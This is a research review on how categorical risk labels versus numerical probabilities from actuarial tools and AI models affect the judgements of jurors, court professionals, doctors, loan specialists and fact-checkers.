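### Risk words without an agreed probability

A reviewer who reads "high risk" has to decide how high the risk is. If one caseworker takes the label to mean 10% and another 60%, they may handle identical claims differently while each believes they are following the model.

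Judges and practitioners prefer categories such as "high risk" to numbers, and the most widely used forensic risk instruments require them. In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich argues that experts should stop using them. He points out that the categories lack agreed definitions, and he cites recent studies suggesting that sorting a continuous estimate into categories doesn't improve prediction. He also argues that each category hides a value judgement that, in court, the jury should make rather than the expert.

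Categories can also distort how large a difference in risk seems. In *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function*, Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 1,008 people for the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of a chance to win $200. Raising that chance by four percentage points increased the average answer by $4.19 from 44% to 48%, $7.55 from 48% to 52%, and $3.81 from 52% to 56%. People valued the increase nearly twice as much when it crossed 50%. By analogy, a claimant whose score moves just past a cut-off may seem much more suspicious than before.

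While preparing another experiment, Schley and colleagues asked 400 people to rank 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". On average, participants ranked "slight chance" as more likely than "tossup", which normally means 50%, so even the order of these expressions is evidently not obvious.

This mechanism is easy to test by asking reviewers what probability they attach to a label. If their answers agree closely, the mechanism can't explain why they decide differently. Putting a numerical definition beside the word, as Public Safety Canada advises, would reduce the ambiguity but might not reduce the distortion, since the gamblers saw percentages and still treated 50% as a boundary. Some reviewers may not need a probability if they understand "high risk" as an instruction to investigate.

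### Who gets blamed for a mistake

A judge who releases a defendant may face criticism if the defendant later commits a crime. The criticism will probably be harsher if an AI system had labeled the defendant "high risk". The label could therefore change the judge's decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this idea into a formal model. For a judge who cares only about the outcome, the threshold for jailing is the same *C*/(*C* + *B*) as before, with *C* now the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble and *B* the harm of releasing someone who offends or misses court. Now add a personal cost *D* for a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail and turns out to be wrong. The threshold drops to

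*C* / (*C* + *B* + *D*).

If *C* is 1 and *B* is 3, the judge should release defendants with a risk of up to 25%. A personal cost of 2 lowers the judge's threshold to 1/6, or about 17%, after a recommendation to jail. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after considering everything, including the recommendation, will then jail a defendant who should be released.

A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If jailing a harmless defendant against that advice brings the judge a personal penalty *E*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *E*)/(*C* + *B* + *E*). If *E* is 1, the threshold is 40%, so the judge releases some defendants they would otherwise consider too risky. In both cases, the decision depends less on what the judge has learned about the defendant in court.

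McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people may hesitate to override an algorithm's recommendation. Doing so might trigger an audit or a public backlash. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains relative to a reference point, and a recommendation may serve as that point. They apply the same reasoning to risk scores, since a doctor may take a high score as advice to order a test. Their proposed remedies include recommending the cautious option less often and having the algorithm output "don't know" in uncertain cases.

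These results come from a model that assumes decision-makers fear personal blame. To support that assumption, researchers would need to find decisions that change when a recommendation adds no information about risk, and the Kentucky bail reform makes it possible to test for this. A change in *c* wouldn't be enough, because a judge would become more willing to jail defendants whether he feared blame or believed the label. Fear of blame could also favour the accused, since a caseworker may demand more evidence before acting on a fraud flag if courts or newspapers punish officials for false accusations.

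### What a missing flag implies

When a system flags some cases, people can also draw conclusions from the absence of a flag. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), a study of warnings on news headlines, argues that when a headline has no warning, readers may assume fact-checkers have approved it, even if nobody has checked it.

Their formal model predicts such an effect for anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine one in five and correctly tag the false ones among them. Ten headlines then carry a warning. Of the remaining 90, 50 are true, so the chance that an untagged headline is true rises from 50% to 56%.

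In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some saw a "disputed" warning on half of the false headlines, while a control group saw no warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning reduced the perceived accuracy of tagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The perceived accuracy of untagged false headlines rose to 0.229. This increase was small, but across all untagged headlines it was about a third as large as the warning's effect on tagged ones.

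A second experiment used a conspicuous "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. People in the control group would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines, compared with 36.2% of unstamped false headlines when other headlines carried the stamp. The researchers had explained that an unstamped headline might be unchecked or true, so the effect doesn't depend on people misunderstanding the policy. It was also reasonable to infer that an unstamped headline was more likely to be true, because 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were. When the researchers added "TRUE" stamps to most of the true headlines, half of the unstamped ones were false, as in the control group, and the effect disappeared.

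Caseworkers in a benefits office often have better grounds for inferring that an unflagged claim has no problem, because the model has scored every claim. But the inference is unreliable for problems that the model can't detect. The DWP's "urgent" flag depends on certain words and phrases, so a message that describes an emergency in other words may not get the flag, and an employee who relies on the flags could leave it until later.

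Other evidence on missing labels is mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports that labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to conventional misleading images, but it also cites a study of headlines that found no such spillover. Patterson and Kunar's participants generally missed more cancers when no message indicated one, although the opposite happened in the experiment that used "cancer likely" only as an alert. None of the four experiments included a group working without the computer, so the misses could mean that a missing message made people less careful, or only that the message helped them where it appeared.

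### How a score can discredit the person it describes

A claimant or patient can often answer a suspicion by explaining the facts, but a label may affect whether anyone believes the explanation. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. One example is a doctor who discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate.

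*Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) applies the concept of testimonial injustice to scores that estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. It discusses a woman named Kathryn, whom an American hospital discharged in July 2020 while she was still in a precarious condition. As she left, she was told that she might not realise how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs, but her word did not outweigh the score from a system called NarxCare.

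Pozzi points out that doctors can't confirm pain as they can confirm a broken bone with an X-ray. They have to decide whether to believe the patient, so they look for what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In 17th-century England, being a gentleman was such a marker. Pozzi argues that doctors now use the risk score as one, although it is a poor basis for judging credibility because it applies correlations from a whole population to one person and the company doesn't disclose how it weights the inputs. Doctors who disbelieve a patient because of such a score therefore do so without good reason.

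According to *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023), the inputs include the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy and the number of specialists consulted. Someone with a serious illness in a rural area may score highly on both, while a patient who misuses opioids but lives near a single doctor might get a low score and seem more credible than they should.

Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles in drug-monitoring databases, except for acute conditions they could verify. The study supports the claim that such records affect whom doctors believe. It is weaker evidence about machine-learning scores, because the databases began as plain records of prescriptions.

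This may also not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because a doctor who follows the score may have no prejudice against the patient. Pozzi replies that the injustice has become structural. For example, criminal history contributes to the score, and American police arrest members of some minorities disproportionately often. A patient can in principle leave a prejudiced doctor for a fairer one, but the new doctor will see the same score.

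### When deferring to an unexplained score is justified

A nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, and a doctor who believes a reliable blood test over a patient's denial does the patient no injustice. Pozzi accepts that doctors may disregard a patient's statement if they have valid reasons, so her critics can reply that a sufficiently reliable score is such a reason, even without an explanation.

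To trust a score that comes without reasons, a reviewer needs evidence that it is reliable for people like the one being reviewed. Pozzi reports that outsiders could not validate NarxCare's opioid risk scores because the company had not published its data sources. Epic, which makes medical records software, introduced a different opioid risk score in 2019. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports that the first external evaluation of Epic's score found discouraging results. Until then, doctors using the score had no independent test of it.

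A label that is reliable for one question may not be reliable for another. In a commentary on Pozzi's argument, Burns describes the prescriber's dilemma as a conflict between a score that indicates a high risk of opioid abuse and a patient who denies it. Both can be right, since someone can belong to a high-risk group and never have misused a drug. A doctor therefore needs to know the label's positive predictive value, because if it is low, disbelieving every denial will usually be a mistake. Even a correct label wouldn't show that the patient is not in pain.

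The reviewer also needs to know roughly what information the score reflects. Otherwise, a doctor can't judge whether a patient's explanation undermines the score, for example when she says she travelled far because no nearer clinic treats her condition. This problem rarely arises with a thermometer, because little that a patient says could change what the reading means.

Finally, people need a way to discover that the score is wrong. NarxCare's maker says nobody should refuse medication based solely on its information, which leaves room for the patient's side of the story. But Pozzi cites research showing that some patients didn't know a risk score had contributed to the refusal, so they had no reason to challenge the score.

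## Vignette experiments: the same risk in words and in numbers

Some vignette experiments keep the case and the risk the same and change only how the text expresses that risk. For example, one group reads that a man is "high risk", and another reads that about 31% of men with his score reoffend.

Most of these experiments concern criminal justice and use actuarial checklists rather than machine learning. One such checklist is the Static-99R, on which an evaluator scores ten items about the age, relationships and criminal record of a man charged with or convicted of a sexual offence. Totals range from −3 to 12, and published tables give the share of men with each score who reoffended, called the *recidivism rate*. The tool separates reoffenders from other men only moderately well. According to *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, its average AUC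 is between 0.66 and 0.68, so a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about two times out of three.

A juror who hears such a result has to decide what a word or percentage based on a score means, much like a caseworker who uses a machine-learning model. The findings may not fully apply to caseworkers, because people may trust a psychologist with a checklist more or less than an algorithm.

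### One score in three formats

In 2014, Jorge Varela and colleagues published an experiment with 211 people who had reported for jury duty in an urban area. Each participant read a tutorial on the Static-99R and a description of an offender, Mr. Donaldson, who had scored either 1 or 6 on it. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* gives the wording of the three formats used to communicate his risk.

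| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 | Difference in risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "Low" risk | "High" risk | Clear |
| Relative risk | Three-quarters of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical rate | Small |
| Recidivism rate | 9.4% rearrested within five years | 31.2% rearrested within five years | Almost none |

In Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, participants then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 6: how likely Donaldson was to commit another sexual offence within five years, how dangerous he was, and whether he needed the strictest and most expensive supervision. The researchers combined the answers into one risk rating.

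People who read a category rated the high scorer as clearly riskier than the low scorer. People who read a recidivism rate gave the two men nearly identical ratings, although one rate was more than three times the other. Most of the effect came from the word "high", which led people to rate the high scorer as riskier than either numerical format did. People who read "low" gave the low scorer the lowest ratings, but that difference could have been due to chance.

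Participants' existing beliefs may explain part of this. Across all versions, 95% said Donaldson would commit another sexual offence within five years. Varela and colleagues cite research in which 75–80% of laypeople believed that sexual offenders reoffend, whereas a meta-analysis put the actual rate at about 11.5%. To someone who expects nearly every offender to reoffend, 9.4% and 31.2% may both seem implausibly low.

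Some participants may also have had trouble with the numbers. Almost 80% of those who read that Donaldson's rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's then said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. Participants tended to call a low score unimportant and hard to understand, especially when it was presented as a category or a relative risk.

Varela and colleagues took the rates in this experiment from the comparison group with the highest recidivism. In the routine sample, which the tool's workbook recommends for most evaluations, the rates for scores of 1 and 6 are 3.8% and 14.7%. An evaluator can therefore report either 14.7% or 31.2% for the same score of 6. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators, in which those who usually worked for the defence favoured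 reporting practices that conveyed the lowest possible risk, including using the routine sample's rates.

Hanson and colleagues have also written new categories for the tool, so a score of 1 now counts as "average risk" and a score of 6 as "well above average". A juror who believes that most sexual offenders reoffend might find "average" much less reassuring than "low".

### Later experiments with jurors

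Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, simulated a hearing on whether to commit a man as a "sexually violent predator", which in the United States can mean confinement after he has served his sentence. Mock jurors heard an expert give one of four Static-99R risk levels, in words or in numbers. Higher levels led to more votes for commitment, but only when the expert used words. Jurors generally overestimated the risk of reoffending, especially when they heard a higher risk in words. They also made little use of the four levels, apparently sorting them into just "low" and "high".

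This agrees with the 2014 results, but *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* (2023) does not. It repeated Varela's design with 166 people from the general population and updated recidivism figures. Participants rated the high scorer as riskier, but the format made no detectable difference. The risk information explained only 9% of the variation in ratings. When the researchers added participants' personality and attitudes, including attitudes towards sex offenders, the share rose to 34%.

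If the 2023 study used the same six versions as the original, it had fewer than 30 people in each, so it could have missed a moderate effect of format. The 2014 study was slightly larger, with about 35 per version. Krauss's experiment makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but because the results conflict, nobody can count on jurors to ignore a percentage or respond to a word.

Ashley Batastini and colleagues tested more directly what probability people infer from a label. They played recorded expert testimony about a violent offender to 155 former jurors. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports that some heard only that he was "medium risk", some heard only which treatment and supervision he needed, and others heard a numerical probability, with or without the other information. Participants who heard no number severely overestimated the chance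 of violence. Those who heard the number gave estimates close to it, even when the expert also called the offender "medium risk". A bar chart and a medical example of base rates made no further difference.

Participants may simply have repeated the number they had heard. The expert gave probabilities for fixed periods, and participants estimated the chance of violence within 7 and within 10 years. When they predicted over a period the expert had not covered, it no longer mattered whether the expert had used words or numbers. Hearing the number therefore corrected their answer to one question without improving their general sense of the man's risk.

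The format also had no effect on the sentence participants favoured or on whether they would release him. The researchers suggest that the seriousness of the crime may have outweighed everything else. *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019) reports a separate experiment that gives less support for using numbers. Its 199 participants, mostly undergraduates, overestimated the risk in every condition.

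### "Low risk" and a claim of innocence

A risk label can also affect whether people believe the person it describes. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the court file can contain an assessment of the defendant's future risk before the judges or jury have decided whether he is guilty. De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (*Justice at Risk?*, 2025) tested whether reading this assessment influences the verdict. They gave 368 Belgian students of law and criminology a case about a serious assault in which the evidence was ambiguous and the defendant said he had gone straight home. One group read no risk assessment. The other two read the same paragraph about how the assessor had judged his risk, but it ended in "low" for one group and "high" for the other.

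Students rated how believable his claim of innocence was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.22 among those who had read "low", 3.28 among those who had read "high", and 3.50 among those who had read no assessment. Compared with no assessment, "low" made his claim more believable, while "high" made no reliable difference. The share who found him guilty was 70% with "low", 73% with no assessment and 79% with "high", but these differences could have been due to chance.

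The assessment concerned what the man might do in future, not what he had done on the night the students were judging, though it may still be reasonable to find a calm man's denial of violence a little more credible. None of the students received the risk as a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether "a 5% risk" would have helped him as much as "low". Two follow-up experiments, with 236 Dutch students and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service, found no effect of the label on how participants weighed the witness statements and the identification. Neither measured credibility, so the main finding still needs a replication.

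### Judges, lawyers and probation officers

Professionals also disagree about what risk labels mean, even though they have seen many more cases than jurors. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) gave a case to 309 American juvenile court professionals, about four-fifths of them probation officers. The case described a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, whom an assessment had put at low, moderate, high or very high risk. Nobody received a number, so the experiment shows how professionals interpret the words but not whether numbers would work better.

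When Michael was labelled low risk, participants estimated on average a 17% chance that he would commit another crime within a year. The average was 37% for moderate risk, 51% for high and only slightly more for very high. Individual estimates ranged from 0 to 50% for "low" and from 0 to about 90% for the top two categories. McPhee and colleagues could not tell which estimates were accurate, because nobody had published the actual reoffending rates for these categories.

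Participants later estimated the risk for an unspecified young person at each of the four levels. This time they clearly separated "high" (61%) from "very high" (73%). Seeing the levels side by side may have made the difference between the top two more noticeable, although this task also left out the facts of Michael's case. A reviewer who opens one file at a time normally sees only one label.

The label had no reliable direct effect on whether participants would send Michael to a residential facility after he tested positive for marijuana, but it may have had an indirect effect. Each step up the risk scale raised the estimated chance of another crime by 18.5 percentage points, and each of those points went with a 0.19-point higher chance of choosing placement. Multiplied together, these give an indirect effect of about 3.5 points per step. However, the link between expecting another crime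 and choosing placement is only a correlation. Some participants may be stricter in general, which would make them more likely to do both. The case also left little room for an effect, since participants put their chance of sending him away at only 10.5% on average.

Before introducing a risk tool, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tested how professionals responded to risk figures. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) describes the test, held in 2013 with 200 judges, prosecutors, public defenders, probation officers and others. They read summaries of six real cases. After each summary, they estimated the offender's chance of a new arrest within three years. They then saw the offender's risk score and the rearrest rate for that score, and estimated again.

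| Case | Rearrest rate shown | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burglary | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Second burglary | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| First theft | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Second theft | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| First drug delivery | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Second drug delivery | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

In the four cases where the average changed reliably, it moved about 15% to 40% of the way towards the rate shown. More than half of all estimates didn't change. In the second drug case, professionals who had just seen a highlighted 26% still put the risk at 50%. They may have known something relevant that the tool left out, or been reluctant to abandon an estimate they had just given.

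Ruback and colleagues also varied how they presented the risk information. Some participants saw only the total score, while others also saw some or all of the points that made it up, and the rearrest rate appeared in either a table or a graph. The extra detail had no detectable effect on the estimates, and the choice of table or graph mattered only in the burglary cases. The experiment shows that percentages have some influence on professionals, but no group received a category in words, so it can't show whether "high risk" would have had more influence.

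In a more recent study of bail, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave cases to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence attorneys. The cases showed the defendant's risk level alongside a probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a range of 30–50%. Neither the size of the number nor the use of a range detectably changed release decisions. Many participants interpreted the number in their own way or set their own criteria for what counted as risky.

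Court professionals may be able to tell 30% from 50% and still make the same decision, because both numbers may be on the same side of their own limit. In a talk on the study, *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, Rodriguez warned that the sample may have been too small to reveal small effects. About 37 people received each of the eight versions of the case, and defence attorneys were the largest group. When participants explained their decisions, they often mentioned risk in general but seldom the number itself.

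In *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, an experiment with 246 people who work in pretrial courts, participants made similar recommendations whether they read probabilities or frequencies, and whether they read the chance of success or of failure. *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* describes an older experiment in which the format did affect judgments. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists thought a patient was more likely to become violent when they read "10 out of 100" than "10%". They were estimating a risk, whereas the court staff were recommending an action, which may depend on much else besides risk.

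### Why professionals prefer words

Forensic clinicians, judges and jurors generally prefer categories to numbers. In the research that Batastini and colleagues review, a main reason evaluators give for avoiding probabilities is that they doubt the evidence supports specific numbers and worry that the apparent precision could mislead the court. This concern is reasonable when a score of 6 can mean 14.7% or 31.2%, but if the number is replaced with "high", the uncertainty remains and readers can no longer see it.

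A person's risk category can also depend on which tool is used. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports that similar tools for assessing sexual offenders don't necessarily put the same person in the same category.

The Pennsylvania participants had a different choice, since every display included a percentage. They gave the highest rank to displays with the full breakdown of the score and the lowest to those with only the total, although the breakdown had not detectably changed their estimates. People's preference for a display is therefore weak evidence that it improves their judgements.

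### Do words distort risk, or make differences visible?

These experiments can be read as showing that words distort judgement by making people overestimate the risk, or that words help people notice a real difference that numbers alone fail to convey. Both readings can be correct because they concern different kinds of error. Suppose two offenders have true risks of 10% and 30%. Readers of the words "low" and "high" might estimate 40% and 80%, while readers of the numbers estimate 25% and 27%. The estimates from the words are much further from the true risks, but they clearly separate the two offenders, which the estimates from the numbers barely do.

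The evidence that words alone inflate estimates is fairly strong, and comes from Krauss's mock jurors, Batastini's former jurors and medical research. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read about side effects in words alone gave higher and less accurate estimates than those who also saw numbers, and the gap was widest for rare side effects. Numbers may have helped in these studies partly because participants could repeat the figures they were shown, but a reviewer who can repeat the right figure is still better off than one whose guess is several times too high.

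There is less support for the idea that words help people see differences in risk. Two experiments found that jurors responded to the level of risk mainly or only when they read it in words, but the 2023 repeat did not find this pattern. Varela's 1-to-6 ratings have no correct value, so we can't tell from them whether readers of "low" and "high" saw a difference of the right size. Krauss's jurors seem to have missed some real differences, since they treated four levels of risk as two.

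Jurors may respond weakly to percentages because they have nothing to compare them with. A juror who reads 31.2% may not know whether this is a lot. Varela's relative-risk format included a comparison with the typical offender, yet participants judged the two men only slightly differently. That counts against the explanation, although the comparison could not have helped participants who believed that the typical offender almost always reoffends.

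The verdicts in Krauss's experiment could instead reflect a low standard for what counts as "likely". In *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 people who had just served as jurors in 14 real commitment hearings. Of these jurors, 82% considered a 15% chance of reoffending enough to call an offender "likely to reoffend". A juror with that standard would vote to commit at both 20% and 50%, even if they understood both numbers.

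The word "low" might still change that juror's vote, because it suggests that the man falls short of the legal standard. The word would then convey the expert's opinion about how much risk is too much, which is the hidden value judgement that Scurich objects to. Varela and colleagues similarly warn that clinicians who use categories implicitly recommend a course of action. Researchers could test this explanation by asking each juror to estimate the risk and to give the lowest risk that would justify commitment, then checking which answer the label changes.

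### What a written case leaves out

Participants don't really detain or release anyone, so these experiments can reveal little about how labels affect reviewers through fear of blame. The experiments also can't show how a label affects the search for evidence, because all participants read the same facts and can't look for more. A real caseworker who sees "possible fraud" can phone the claimant, request bank statements or do neither, and the label may influence that choice.

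Courtroom testimony is also more complicated than these cases. Jurors may hear opposing experts present the same score in different formats, and they discuss the case before voting. *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople* notes some evidence that vignette studies predict behaviour in court, but acknowledges that they offer less and poorer material than a real trial.

The published results also leave out many people who misunderstood or missed details of the case. McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 participants who had failed at least one question about it. Of these, 123 had given the wrong risk level or skipped that question, which was most common among those who had read "very high". De Beuf and colleagues excluded 149 of the 520 students who completed their first experiment for similar reasons. These exclusions make sense for studying people who noticed the label, but busy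 reviewers may also overlook it.

Finally, most participants see the label only once and never learn what the defendant went on to do. A judge who hears "moderate" several times a day may learn how defendants with that label behave, or may stop paying attention to it. Researchers can find out which happens only by studying decisions by sitting judges.

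## Experiments comparing labels with probabilities from a working model

When researchers keep the same model and change only the display, any reliable difference in people's accuracy comes from the display. Two recent experiments of this kind measured people's decisions while they could see the model's output, and the results differed. Another measured what people had learned from the model after the researchers took it away.

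### Loan specialists and a label at 50%

Dreyfuss and Hoong ran their experiment in October and November 2024 and described it in a paper dated July 2025. The participants were 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 60 past applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender that knew whether the borrowers had repaid on time. They made ten practice decisions without AI, then ten with each of five displays, in random order.

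| Display | What the specialist saw beside the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 67.8% |
| Probability | The model's estimate of the chance of repayment | 69.8% |
| Label at 30% | Whether the score was above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Label at 50% | Whether the score was above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Label at 70% | Whether the score was above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The label read "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above" or "No, this applicant's AI score is below", followed by the cut-off. Specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision, whether they approved a borrower who repaid or refused one who did not. Since both kinds of mistake cost them the same, the best cut-off for someone relying on the model alone was 50%. Labels at 30% and 70% were included for comparison, to check whether a two-way label would work with any cut-off.

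With the label at 50%, specialists were right 4 percentage points more often than with the probability and 6 points more often than without AI. Showing the probability did not reliably improve accuracy over having no AI. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model would have been right 82% of the time. The label therefore closed about a third of the accuracy gap between specialists who saw the probability and the model.

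Without help, these experienced people did little better than someone who approved everybody. They had less information than they would have at work, because each application showed only the loan amount, the repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 4-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 7.3 points. When the researchers adjusted for which applications each person received, the difference fell to 2.9 points. The experiment's public registration, *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024), lists a planned sample of 300 participants, twice as many as finished the experiment.

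Other details make a fluke less likely. The researchers predicted before the experiment that the 50% label would do best. That label beat the probability display wherever it came in the sequence of five. The result also held without the quarter of participants recruited through Prolific, a survey platform where the researchers had to screen out people pretending to be loan specialists.

Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% label, about three seconds (7%) less than with the probability. The experiment was not designed to detect differences in time, but this difference was just large enough to be statistically reliable.

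### Why the other two cut-offs did not help

Accuracy with the labels at 30% and 70% was close to accuracy without AI. All three labels were equally short and easy to read, so simplicity alone can't explain why one of them worked.

As the theory of coarsening predicts, a label at the wrong cut-off leads people to make mistakes. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gets a "No" from a label with a 70% cut-off, and one with a 40% chance gets a "Yes" from a label with a 30% cut-off. The specialists partly allowed for this by approving applicants after a "No" more often when the cut-off was higher, but not enough to make these labels useful.

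Some agencies, such as Rotterdam, set their cut-off by how many cases they can investigate. The loan experiment provides no evidence that a label based on such a cut-off would improve a caseworker's decisions, and the results at 30% and 70% suggest it might not.

The experiment also doesn't show why the 50% label worked. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, specialists accept a marginal case because the label groups it with stronger ones. But specialists were paid equally for both kinds of correct decision, so "above 50" also amounted to a recommendation to approve. They may have found a yes or no easier to follow than a number. The 50% label would do best in that case too, because following the label at the other cut-offs produces more mistakes.

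### How the specialists combined the label with their own view

For most applications, specialists also estimated the chance of repayment before they saw the model's output. Most approved loans when their final estimate was above 50% and refused them when it was below. The mistakes therefore came mainly from the estimates, not from a failure to act on them. When the screen showed the probability, specialists gave too much weight to their own first impression.

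With the 50% label, the specialists tended to follow the model when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and kept to their own view outside that range. Most of the improvement came from approving people who later repaid but whom the specialists might otherwise have refused, especially when the specialists' own estimate was near the middle of the scale.

Some groups gained more than others. Compared with having no AI, the 50% label raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups were about equally accurate without AI. Less experienced specialists started 8 points behind their more experienced colleagues and made up about half of that gap. Specialists gained 7.4 points if they thought they had little knowledge that the model lacked, and 4.2 if they thought they had more. The sample was small and these comparisons divide it many ways, so the exact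 figures may differ in another group.

Dreyfuss and Hoong used the same data to simulate giving each specialist a personal cut-off. According to their statistical model, 45% of specialists would do better with a label whose cut-off was 30% or 70%, and accuracy would rise by a further 2.5 points on average. The simulation is based on ten decisions per person with each display. They were planning a second experiment to test the predictions.

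At the end, participants could choose their display for some further decisions. The probability was chosen by 69 people, a label by 45 and no AI by 35. About half of those who had done best with a label still chose the probability, so an office that let its staff choose the display would probably not get the most accurate decisions. Many participants said that their ideal cut-off would be above 50%. The researchers suggest that a high cut-off may seem natural because lenders train their staff to look for clearly good applicants.

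### The condition on which the result depends

The specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so a perfect reviewer would have ignored the application and followed the model. Any display that led people to follow the model more often, at the right cut-off, would have raised accuracy.

The result may therefore not apply to a caseworker who can phone the claimant. In the July 2025 paper, Dreyfuss and Hoong describe further experiments in progress, in which participants have information that was not given to the model, such as an interview.

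The participants also knew more about the label than most reviewers do. Before each set of decisions, they learned what share of borrowers repaid, how accurate the model was and how the label worked for good and bad borrowers, and they could look this up again at any time. The label included the cut-off and contained no accusation. The experiment therefore tests the effect of merging scores when the designer explains how they were merged. Its results may not apply to a caseworker who sees "possible fraud" with no cut-off or error rate.

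### Fact-checkers who could search the web

Agarwal and colleagues had calculated that their fact-checkers would do nearly as well with three bands as with the full probability, and they tested this in September 2024. Their plan, set out beforehand in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), was for 2,000 participants to each judge eight statements under each of several arrangements.

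In the arrangements where a person made every decision, participants saw either the model's full probability, the average probability for one of three bands, or only the share of all statements that were true.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Share of true statements only | 68.9% |
| Average for one of three bands | 72.5% |
| Full probability | 72.3% |

The bands and the full probability both helped, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance. The researchers had designed the experiment to probably detect a difference of 1.4 points, so it would very likely have detected a 4-point benefit like the one in the loan experiment.

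Participants took practically the same number of seconds per statement with the three-level bands as with the full range of probabilities, and they were equally likely to report using an outside source.

Participants saw a number for each band and no words, so the experiment shows only that merging the scores into bands caused no measurable loss. It might have caused one if each reader had needed to guess what probability "likely" stood for.

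### Blood cells and what people learn from a display

Someone who works with a display for months may judge cases differently even when the display is off. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 300 novices, who looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and an abnormally high number of them is evidence of cancer.

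The experiment had three phases. Participants first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. In the second phase, they gave their own estimate for each image and then saw the output of a neural network that was right 94% of the time. In the final phase, they judged images without seeing the network's output or the right answers. More accurate estimates in this phase gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

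The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three displays of output from the same network. The first showed the network's original probabilities, which were cautious because the researchers had trained the network on human estimates, giving it a human level of certainty. The second showed probabilities recalibrated to match the network's actual accuracy. The third showed only a category, blast or not.

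A network that is right 94% of the time must give most images a probability close to 0% or 100% to be well calibrated. The recalibrated probabilities therefore often looked much like the categories.

The researchers measured calibration by grouping the estimates, with all those of about 80% in one group, all those of about 90% in another, and so on. For group *k*, let *p* be the average estimate, *o* the actual share of blasts and *n* the number of estimates, out of *N* in total. The calibration error is then

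Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²,

which is zero for someone whose estimates match the facts perfectly.

| Display in the second phase | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy before | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70.3% | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | Essentially unchanged | 69.2% | 3.0 points |
| Categories | 0.067 | Essentially unchanged | 67.3% | 2.6 points |

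Calibration improved only among people who had seen the cautious probabilities. Accuracy improved a little in all three groups, and the differences between those gains could easily be due to chance.

At the start, participants in every group were far too confident. Nearly half of their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The researchers fitted a curve relating participants' estimates to how often cells were really blasts. On that curve, a typical participant's estimate of 90% corresponded to a real chance of about 65%. After practice with the cautious probabilities, it corresponded to about 77%.

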